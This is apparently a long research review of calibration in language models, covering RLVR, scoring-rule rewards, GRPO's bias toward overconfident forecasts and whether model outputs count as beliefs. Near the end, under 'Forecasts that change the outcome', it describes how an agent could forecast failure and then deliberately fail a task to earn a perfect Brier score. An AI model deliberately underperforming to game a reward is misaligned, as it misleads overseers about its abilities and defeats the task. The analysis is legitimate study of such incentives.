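Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They took 64 samples for each question at temperature 1 and recorded the probability of the token that gave the decision. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this probability was above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of samples, depending on the model. On OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe, the range was 94.6% to 99.8%.

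They then took questions on which the model gave one label a probability close to 1 and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that, at the decision token, the model extracts a conclusion from the reasoning without assessing whether it is correct.

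The swap is good evidence for extraction, because the borrowed reasoning was about a different question and should have made a careful judge hesitate. It is weaker evidence that the token never reflects uncertainty, because each borrowed chain had led to a definite label. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the reasoning leaves two answers open.

The paper calls its starting models "base" models, but they had almost certainly gone through post-training. Its prompts use the markers that separate Qwen3's thinking from its answer, and when it discusses whether the results generalize, it treats well-calibrated instruction-tuned models as the missing comparison. Nakkiran and colleagues also list "Qwen3-8B" as a post-trained model and "Qwen3-8B-Base" as the pretrained one. The 64-sample test was therefore run on models that had already learned to reason, so it can't show what pretraining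 alone produces.

Yaldiz and colleagues infer from the lack of less certain samples that RLVR cannot improve calibration, since it has no calibrated responses to reinforce. But a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores the decision token's probability, so it would not favour calibrated responses even if they were common. The shortage matters more for a reward that does depend on calibration, because there would be little variation in the token's probability to select from.

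### When calibration error is just the error rate

The same study trained each model in two ways on 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning used log loss on the correct label, and the model answered without reasoning. RLVR used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the model reasoned before answering. Neither OpenBookQA (science questions) nor XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts) appeared in training. The table averages the published results over the three model sizes, in percent.

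| Test | Start: wrong | Start: ECE | Supervised: wrong | Supervised: ECE | RLVR: wrong | RLVR: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 25.0 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 13.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 20.7 | 19.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| XSTest | 20.2 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 15.3 |

A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. The starting models and the RLVR models came close to this on every test. RLVR lowered ECE because the models made fewer mistakes while their confidence stayed near 1.

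The supervised models had much lower ECEs, including on the two tests they had not trained on. This fits the account based on log loss, but the models differed both in training method and in whether they reasoned before answering. The supervised models answered immediately, so their token probabilities could not reflect an answer already reached in a chain of thought. Separating the two effects would also require applying RLVR to a model that answers immediately and supervised training to one that reasons first. The researchers also chose each trained model's best checkpoint by its test results, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

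### Small differences near 1

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't show whether probabilities crowded near 1 still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Yaldiz and colleagues report several calibration error values but no AUROC, which would measure that ranking, so their data don't fully support their claim that decision tokens carry no confidence information.

In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, too high for them to be read as the chance that an answer was right. But their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any method compared, which made them the best available guide to which answers to check. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the model's answers were right, reached 0.66, and the confidence that the RLVR model stated in words reached only 0.50.

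This ranking ability transferred poorly to six other sets of questions, where the same model's AUROC averaged 0.60. A second model, trained by RLVR on mathematics, had an AUROC of 0.52 both on mathematics and on unfamiliar subjects, barely better than guessing.

Damani and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to their model usually committing to an answer during its reasoning, an explanation the swap experiment also supports. This doesn't explain why the ranking survived on HotpotQA. One possible reason is that HotpotQA responses averaged only 92 tokens, so the reasoning may have fixed the answer less firmly than a worked solution does. Another is that Damani and colleagues averaged the probability over all the tokens of an answer. HotpotQA answers are often names or phrases, and a model that is unsure of a fact may also be unsure of the next word in the answer, whereas a mathematical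 answer usually repeats a number from the last line of the working.

On mathematics, the RLVR model's solutions and final hidden state contained information about whether its answers were right, even though the probability of the answer token hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that read the problem and the model's solution had an AUROC of 0.78, and a linear function of the model's final hidden state had an AUROC of 0.65.

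*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a measure of confidence over the whole response. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with its separate thinking stage turned off. Average confidence on AIME24, a very hard mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Their formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. But for a 500-token response with an average token probability of 0.98, that product would be about 0.00004, so the reported values are probably averages per token. If so, the rise mostly reflects more predictable wording, much like the fall in entropy that other studies of RLVR describe.

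On average across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of this confidence measure fell from 0.31 to 0.26. Ma and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in only the bins where confidence was higher, and it grew from 0.31 to 0.36. ECE can therefore fall while overconfidence grows if accuracy rises at the same time.

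The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Token probabilities across the whole solution still ranked answers fairly well after RLVR, whereas the probability of the answer token did not in the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tests. But the difference would make sense if a model writes less predictable text on harder problems, and assigns lower probabilities to steps in the working than to the final number. In that case, probabilities across the whole solution could be misleading on a problem that looks routine but contains a trap.

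Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that any policy with the best expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that a single-response policy is among the best, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

### Answer shares after long reasoning

On long answers to scientific questions, answer shares seem to hold up better than token probabilities. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven mostly scientific question sets. On the two hardest sets, GPQA and SciBench (university-level calculations), reasoning models wrote more than 4,000 tokens per response.

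Müller and colleagues first measured the probability of the answer letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether they were right or wrong. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept a spread of probabilities and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. The researchers observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. They suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but the details are not public.

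The result for Qwen3 conflicts with the 64-sample test, in which nearly every decision token had a probability above 0.99. The set-ups differ in many ways. Müller and colleagues showed the model three worked examples, forced it to produce a valid letter and rescaled the probabilities over the available letters, and some of their questions were much harder. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters. The results show at least that reasoning models, even within one family, don't always extract an answer with near-certainty.

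Müller and colleagues also warn that recalibration can't help once the probabilities have collapsed, because recalibration needs scores that still rank right answers above wrong ones. This condition is easy to test with an AUROC. The HotpotQA model met it and the mathematics model did not, although their probabilities were about equally extreme, so a histogram of confidence values can't show whether a model meets it.

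The second experiment compared four ways to measure confidence in long responses. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, as did the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was right. Multiplying confidence over the tokens of a response produced values near zero. Only the answer share, estimated from ten samples, was well calibrated across models and subjects.

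Müller and colleagues present this as extending earlier work from short answers to long reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had also tested chains of thought on mathematics and found poor calibration, so the two papers partly disagree. One reason may be the form of the questions. For multiple choice, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately and grouped the responses by whether they accepted that option, so a question with four options became four yes-or-no questions.

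Another reason may be how they summarized the results. Their main comparison uses the correlation between each bin's confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when the confidence is wrong. If accuracy were always 0.75 plus a quarter of the share, the correlation would be 1, yet answers with a share of 0.6 would be right 90% of the time. Their calibration plots also looked good, so the finding doesn't rest on the correlation alone. It is safer to conclude that accuracy reliably rises with the share than that a share of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right.

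Answer shares also fail when a model makes the same mistake in every chain. Müller and colleagues identify this problem, though they saw no sign that it was common in their data. Reward training could make it more common by moving nearly all of a model's chains to one answer, right or wrong, which leaves little disagreement to measure. The overconfidence of post-trained models on competition-level mathematics may be an early form of this problem.

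These experiments all used open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, not the leading closed models of 2026. An outside user can still test a closed model's answer shares without seeing token probabilities, by sampling many responses to questions with known answers and grouping them by meaning. The main obstacle is cost, since 50 samples of several thousand tokens each add up to a few hundred thousand tokens per question.

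## What scoring-rule training has achieved

In theory, a scoring-rule reward teaches a model to state its probability of being right. Only experiments can show how close training comes to this in practice, and whether the stated probabilities stay accurate on new kinds of questions.

### RLCR on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with either ordinary RLVR or RLCR, whose reward combines correctness with a Brier score. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, and trained one pair of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table describes the models' stated confidence. Its last column averages over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

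| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

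RLCR cost almost no accuracy on familiar questions and greatly reduced the calibration error.

Ordinary RLVR also lowered ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, but higher accuracy explains the whole drop. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 0.93 for the base model (0.397 + 0.53) and 1.00 for the RLVR model (0.63 + 0.37). Had confidence stayed at 0.93 while accuracy rose, ECE would have fallen to about 0.30, so the change in confidence made calibration worse. On the unfamiliar datasets, where RLVR hardly changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

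The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the RLVR model never learned to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues got one by adding a sentence to its finished response. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first, as the RLCR model does, lowered its ECE only to 0.34, and telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the prompt.

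The low ECE is weak evidence that the RLCR model's confidence is informative. A constant confidence of 0.62, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA, would have a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly worse than the model's 0.21. The difference was larger (0.19 for the model against 0.25) on a version of the test with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, probably because a missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt.

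The reduction in calibration error also varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after RLVR, while Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after RLVR. Both RLCR models had an AUROC of only 0.58.

Damani and colleagues also tried replacing the Brier score with a log score, which in theory can reward a model for giving up. In an artificial task, a model saw at most five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. The one trained with the Brier score made real predictions, with 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, so the incentive to give up does not always take effect.

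### Unfamiliar questions

The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA has an average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, but the table shows that its results differ greatly between tasks. The last column gives the Brier score (lower is better) the model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy on that test.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
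| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA. The constant is a demanding standard because setting it requires labelled answers from the same test, but the result still shows that the model's stated confidence was often too high or too low overall.

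The model's accuracy was 79 percentage points higher on CommonsenseQA, where it was nearly always right, than on SimpleQA, where it was nearly always wrong. Its average confidence, estimated from accuracy and ECE, was only about 15 points higher, at roughly 0.61 compared with 0.46. The model may have learned the overall difficulty of its training questions and adjusted too little when the difficulty changed.

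The RLCR model's ranking of answers transferred better. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74 on four of the six tests, but only 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model had a much lower ECE than the RLCR model (0.09 against 0.30), but its AUROC was 0.50. Its ECE was low because it stated nearly full confidence everywhere and nearly all its answers on this test were right. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

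### Comparison with a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues trained two classifiers on the RLVR model's responses, one with log loss and one with the Brier score, to see whether ordinary supervised learning would do as well. Each classifier was a separate model with 7 billion parameters.

On HotpotQA, RLCR was slightly better calibrated than the two classifiers, with an ECE of 0.03 against their 0.07 and 0.09. On mathematics, all three had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR ranked answers as well as the classifiers only after a warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

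As a side effect, the warm-up lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without it. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks. For the HotpotQA models, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.24 and 0.33 for the classifiers, and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 and 0.60. The differences were smaller for the mathematics models but in the same direction. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because one network both solves the problem and judges the solution, and because the judgement has to adapt as the model improves. They did not test these explanations separately.

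The RLCR paper tests whether the written analyses contain useful information. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from RLCR responses, with the stated confidence removed, than from RLVR responses. For the 7-billion-parameter classifier, it made little difference which responses were used. A large classifier can apparently infer from the solution alone what the analysis states.

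### Consistency across samples

A stated confidence that measures something stable should not depend on luck in sampling. Damani and colleagues tested this by holding the RLCR model's answer fixed and sampling several analyses of it. The stated confidence usually varied little. A model that always wrote the same number would also pass this test, but the RLCR model's confidence varied noticeably more when they sampled complete new solutions to the same question, so it depended on the solution.

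When only one answer can be right, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to at most 1. A model that is 100% confident in each of two different answers has a total of 2. The researchers collected the different answers that a model gave to each question and added up its average confidence in each. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks they exceeded 1, but by less than the RLVR model's totals did.

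The stated confidence also added information beyond how often the model gave each answer. Across seven datasets, weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts, because the training algorithm can distort the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to forecast whether an event would happen, using a log score as the reward. In the first experiment, the events belonged to 20 categories with known rates, and a minimal model chose a percentage from 1 to 99 for each category. With GRPO, the model learned to answer 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. Its ECE was 0.24.

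Two other policy-gradient methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), gave an ECE of 0.005 or less with the same reward. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ in how they compare a response's reward with the expected reward. PPO subtracts a second network's estimate of the expected reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the responses to the prompt, including the one being scored, and then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

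The division causes the overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and the model writes a group of two responses that forecast 0.7 and 0.8. The 0.8 forecast scores 0.13 more than the 0.7 forecast if the event happens and 0.41 less if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.03 less, so training should favour 0.7. But in a group of two, GRPO always turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1. The 0.8 forecast gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, for an average of +0.4, so training reinforces it. A forecast of 0.99 compared with one of 0.98 also gets +0.4, so the forecasts keep rising to the top of the scale.

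For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for how strongly GRPO reinforces a forecast $q$ of an event with chance $p$:

$$\frac{p\,[r(q,1)-\mu_1]}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,[r(q,0)-\mu_0]}{\sigma_0}$$

The reward is $r(q,1)$ if the event happens and $r(q,0)$ if it does not. For each outcome, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the group's forecasts. Without the division by $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the expression is highest at $q = p$, as a proper scoring rule requires. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal and the maximum stays there. Once the forecasts gather above 0.5, their rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$ and the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence. This pushes the forecasts higher, which widens the gap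 between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$.

When the forecasts are close together, the divisors almost completely cancel the scoring rule. A slightly higher forecast then gains whenever $p$ is above one half, regardless of the forecasts' values. The same happens with the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for that score, though they trained only with the log score.

Removing the division fixed GRPO's calibration in their experiments, with an ECE of 0.002 on the artificial task. The remaining term is the true advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which makes the updates slightly smaller without changing their direction. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a model to forecast future events, had already dropped the division. Damani and colleagues followed it, so RLCR's results come from a modified GRPO.

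### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration interfere with each other during training. They prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, the update that most improves accuracy points partly against the update that most improves calibration. This result is about updates during training, so it is compatible with the theorem that RLCR's best policy is both accurate and calibrated.

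Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the solution tokens for correctness and the confidence-statement tokens for calibration. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 in their own run of RLCR. DCPO's advantage was mostly in accuracy, which RLCR had barely reduced in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Ma and colleagues' tests included much harder competition problems, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

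Damani and colleagues had also tried separating the updates, with less success. Starting from a finished RLVR model, they applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held steady, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC was 0.53, both worse than with RLCR. When they applied the same reward to the whole response, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and accuracy fell to zero. DCPO trains both parts together from the start, which may be why separation worked better with DCPO.

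DCPO has a flaw that its test results don't reveal. It compares the stated confidence with the average of two numbers, namely whether this response is right (1 or 0) and the share of the group's responses that are right. The penalty is the absolute gap, which is not a proper scoring rule. In the running example, a policy that always answers A gets a whole group right on 60% of the questions and a whole group wrong on the rest. The average of the two numbers is then 1 or 0, and stating a confidence of $q$ costs

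$$0.6\,(1-q) + 0.4\,q = 0.6 - 0.2\,q$$

This is lowest at $q = 1$, so the best policy always states full confidence. If the gap were squared, the best confidence to state would be 0.6. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives calibrated confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule. DCPO may have scored well because the model could often distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones, which would make extreme confidences nearly accurate. DCPO also still divides by the group's standard deviation.

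### Token probabilities and lists of answers

Yaldiz and colleagues add a term to reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probability of the decision token. According to their summary, this lowers ECE by up to 9 percentage points while keeping the accuracy of RLVR. Their figures also show probabilities less crowded near 1. The remaining error may still be large. Ordinary RLVR gave their smallest model an ECE of 24.4% on CommonsenseQA, so even the largest reported reduction would leave about 15%. Supervised fine-tuning, which had the model answer without reasoning, reached 7.4%.

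Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers with a confidence for each. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a list of three contained 0.77 acceptable diagnoses on average. Three separate responses from an RLCR model contained 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was acceptable only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single response from the RLCR model. The reward counts the right answers in the list regardless of order, so the model isn't trained to put the best one first.

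Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the list as a whole. When only one answer can be right, they compare the sum of the confidences with how often the list contains the right answer. This measure can miss errors in the individual confidences. In the running example, A is right 60% of the time, but a model could give A, B and C about one third each. The confidences would add up to 1 and the list would always contain the right answer, so the list would be perfectly calibrated.

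### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts of outside events are a cleaner test than question answering, because the model doesn't determine what it is scored on. In their second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used the results of a laboratory screen in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. Qwen3-4B forecast whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test used genes that the model had not seen in training.

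GRPO again produced overconfident forecasts, with an ECE of 0.29. Without the division, its ECE was 0.036, while PPO's was 0.038 and RLOO's was 0.040. Their AUROC was 0.72, so the forecasts were also moderately informative. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on noisy outcomes can teach a model to make real predictions. Bereket and Leskovec caution that the written reasoning behind these forecasts isn't necessarily rigorous.

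The forecasts are calibrated for a data set in which half of the cases show a strong effect. Bereket and Leskovec balanced it this way for simplicity, although strong effects are rare in the original screen. If only 5% of cases in ordinary use showed a strong effect, and the cases were otherwise similar, a forecast of 0.5 should be lowered to 0.05 and one of 0.8 to about 0.17. The order of the forecasts would still be right, but anyone who took the numbers literally would expect far too many strong effects.

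### Forecasts that change the outcome

A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast $q$ that a bank will fail, and some of them withdraw their money, so that the chance of failure becomes $0.2 + 0.6q$. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.5. The expected Brier penalty is

$$0.2 + 0.2\,q\,(1-q)$$

which is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.20 at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. The accurate forecast therefore has the worst score of all. A model does best by saying that the bank will certainly survive, after which it fails 20% of the time, or that it will certainly fail, after which it does so 80% of the time.

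A weaker influence causes a smaller error. If the chance of failure is $0.2 + 0.1q$, the forecast that scores best is about 0.19, but the bank then fails about 22% of the time.

Scoring-rule training could give a model an incentive to make its forecasts come true if developers trained it on live forecasts that people act on, or had an agent forecast the success of a task that it then carried out. For example, an agent that forecast a 0% chance of success and deliberately failed would get a perfect Brier score. Training on past events does not create this incentive, because the forecast comes too late to change them. However, a model trained only on past events could still become inaccurate in use once people started to respond to its forecasts.

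### What would show general predictive meaning

So far, scoring-rule training can produce accurate forecasts on questions like those used in training. To show that a model's stated probabilities have a general predictive meaning, researchers would have to train it on many subjects, stop training, and test it on subjects and outcomes not used in training. They would report each subject separately, since overconfidence on one and underconfidence on another can cancel out in an average.

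On every subject, the model should get a better Brier score than it would by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy on that subject, without any correction fitted to labelled answers. RLCR clearly beat this baseline on one of six unfamiliar tests. The model's confidences in competing answers to the same question should also add up to no more than 1 on unfamiliar subjects.

The test should include invented events whose chances the researchers control. If a new clue raises an event's chance from 0.6 to 0.9, the forecast should rise by the same amount, but rewording that doesn't affect the chance shouldn't change the forecast. Repeating the test with a different share of positive cases, and telling the model about the change, would show whether it can adjust its forecasts or only repeats the rates it learned in training.

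## Whether any output still counts as a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who measure a language model's confidence often write as if they were measuring credences, and Keeling and Street argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that most of them mean this literally. One reason is that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, which makes sense only if models have some. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but call the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect credences even if models had them. They describe training only as next-token prediction, so they leave open how reinforcement learning affects whether a model's outputs can be read as credences.

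### Three tests

On a mentalist account, a credence is a real state that causes behaviour together with the agent's values. On a behaviourist account, it is a number that an observer works out from the agent's choices. Either way, people commonly expect a credence to do three things:

1. It answers to how things are, so that a high credence in something false is a mistake.
2. It changes with evidence, and stays put when nothing relevant has changed.
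3. It guides choice together with what the agent values. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance may take an umbrella to a wedding but not on a run.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) apply the first test and conclude that reinforcement learning may create beliefs where pretraining alone did not. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. They argue that a base model's internal states serve to fit text, so a false state that helps to predict text is not defective and therefore not a belief. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states. They concede that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true, which may be too loose a connection to truth.

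In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that we can't infer what a system contains from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A base model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

Researchers also disagree about whether the second test applies. Hofweber and colleagues think that it doesn't yet, because a model without perception has no clear equivalent of evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models do learn from the prompt, and that one might reasonably expect some consistency within a conversation. Learning from the prompt seems enough for a test, since people also learn much of what they know from reading. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models had high confidence when they received evidence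 that fitted the question, and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. The low confidence is correct only if it was already low before the models received the evidence, because irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged.

For the third test, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a workable standard. An agent that maximizes expected value switches from one action to another at an exact level of belief. Language models choose with some randomness, so the paper requires only that an action become steadily more likely as the belief that favours it grows.

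### Why one choice does not reveal a belief

Suppose a policy can choose between an option with a 0.6 chance of a reward of 1 and an option with a 0.3 chance of a reward of 2. Both have an expected reward of 0.6. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each a probability of 0.5 for every value of $\beta$. Anyone who read these probabilities as credences would wrongly conclude that the options are equally likely to succeed, when the first is twice as likely to succeed as the second. If the larger reward were 2.1 instead of 2, the best policy without a penalty would always pick the option less likely to succeed.

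The main argument against inferring a credence from a policy is that action reflects belief and value together, and many combinations of the two lead to the same action. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) faces the same problem in inferring a model's values, rather than its beliefs, from its medical decisions. A model that orders a test might give the disease a 50% chance and treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, or give it a 10% chance and treat a missed case as more than nine times as bad. The paper therefore elicits the model's probability of disease separately.

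The argument does not apply if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because every correct answer then has the same value and an answer's expected reward is its probability of being correct. But a policy's probabilities can still differ greatly from the expected rewards that shaped them.

The table shows these two problems separately. A question has two possible answers, A and B, one of which is right, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. In the base case, A is right 60% of the time. In one variation, a clue raises this to 90%. In the other, there is no clue, but the developer doubles the reward for a correct B. All values in the table are for the best policy under each objective.

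| Number for A | At first | With the clue | With B's reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a credence should be | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Token probability or answer share, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token probability, β = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.12 |
| Chance recovered from the log-ratio, β = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Stated confidence, reward includes a Brier score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the model with the Brier score answers B and states a confidence of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for A.

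The argument applies fully to rewards learned from human preferences. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct response and 0.3 for a confident tone. A plainly worded response that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 on average, while a confident one that is right 40% of the time scores 0.7, so training favours the confident response. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, and raters may also like longer answers or a friendlier tone. The same problem arises in RLVR if developers add a bonus for format or a penalty for length. However, developers know the size of those terms and can subtract them, whereas nobody knows exactly how much tone contributed to a rater's choice.

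### Whether people are any easier to read

One reply is that people also reveal their credences only through action, if speech counts as action. Decision theorists therefore look at many choices instead of one. Keeling and Street cite a theorem by Savage that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a single set of credences. These preferences also determine the agent's values, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

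Varying the stakes of a bet can narrow down an agent's credence. A bet that wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking only if the event's chance is above $1/(r+1)$. If an agent cares only about points, and takes the bet at $r = 9$ but refuses it at $r = 4$, its credence in the event is between 0.1 and 0.2.

Researchers can ask people for their credences and pay them in a way that rewards honesty. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment of $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if a statement is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, where $x$ is the credence that the person reports. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects 76 cents for reporting 0.6 and 67 cents for reporting 0.9. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

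The difference between people and language models is real but smaller than it looks, because payment reveals a person's credence only if they want the money more than anything else the answer might bring. Someone who would give up a few cents to sound sure will still overstate their confidence. So people's answers can also reflect values as well as beliefs, and experimenters reduce this problem by choosing stakes that most people care about.

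Paying a person according to a scoring rule gives them a reason to report a credence they already have, whereas scoring-rule training changes a network until its reports score well, and may produce an estimate that was not there before. The reports after training are therefore poor evidence of what the model believed earlier, but that is no reason to deny that the resulting estimate is a credence.

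### Varying the stakes for a language model

The method of many choices also works on language models, at least in part. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting which condition of a social science experiment would have the higher result. For each case, they collected responses to 16 different prompts. In three of the prompts they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, usually with a stated threshold, penalty for error or bet.

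Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses. They estimated the number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for these models stayed accurate for kinds of decision and domains that they had left out when fitting the method. Weaker models were much less predictable.

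The best evidence that the number is a belief, and not just a general impression of how ill a patient looks, comes from the points at which decisions changed. Such an impression would also affect all 16 responses, but it would not explain why the switching points follow the odds. Smolin and Wilder used bets with $r$ equal to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which a risk-neutral bettor should accept above 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They also stated the same thresholds directly and as penalties for error. Of three models they examined closely, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched nearest to the right points, and its results differed little between the three wordings. Weaker models often required a higher belief when the prompt called the decision a bet.

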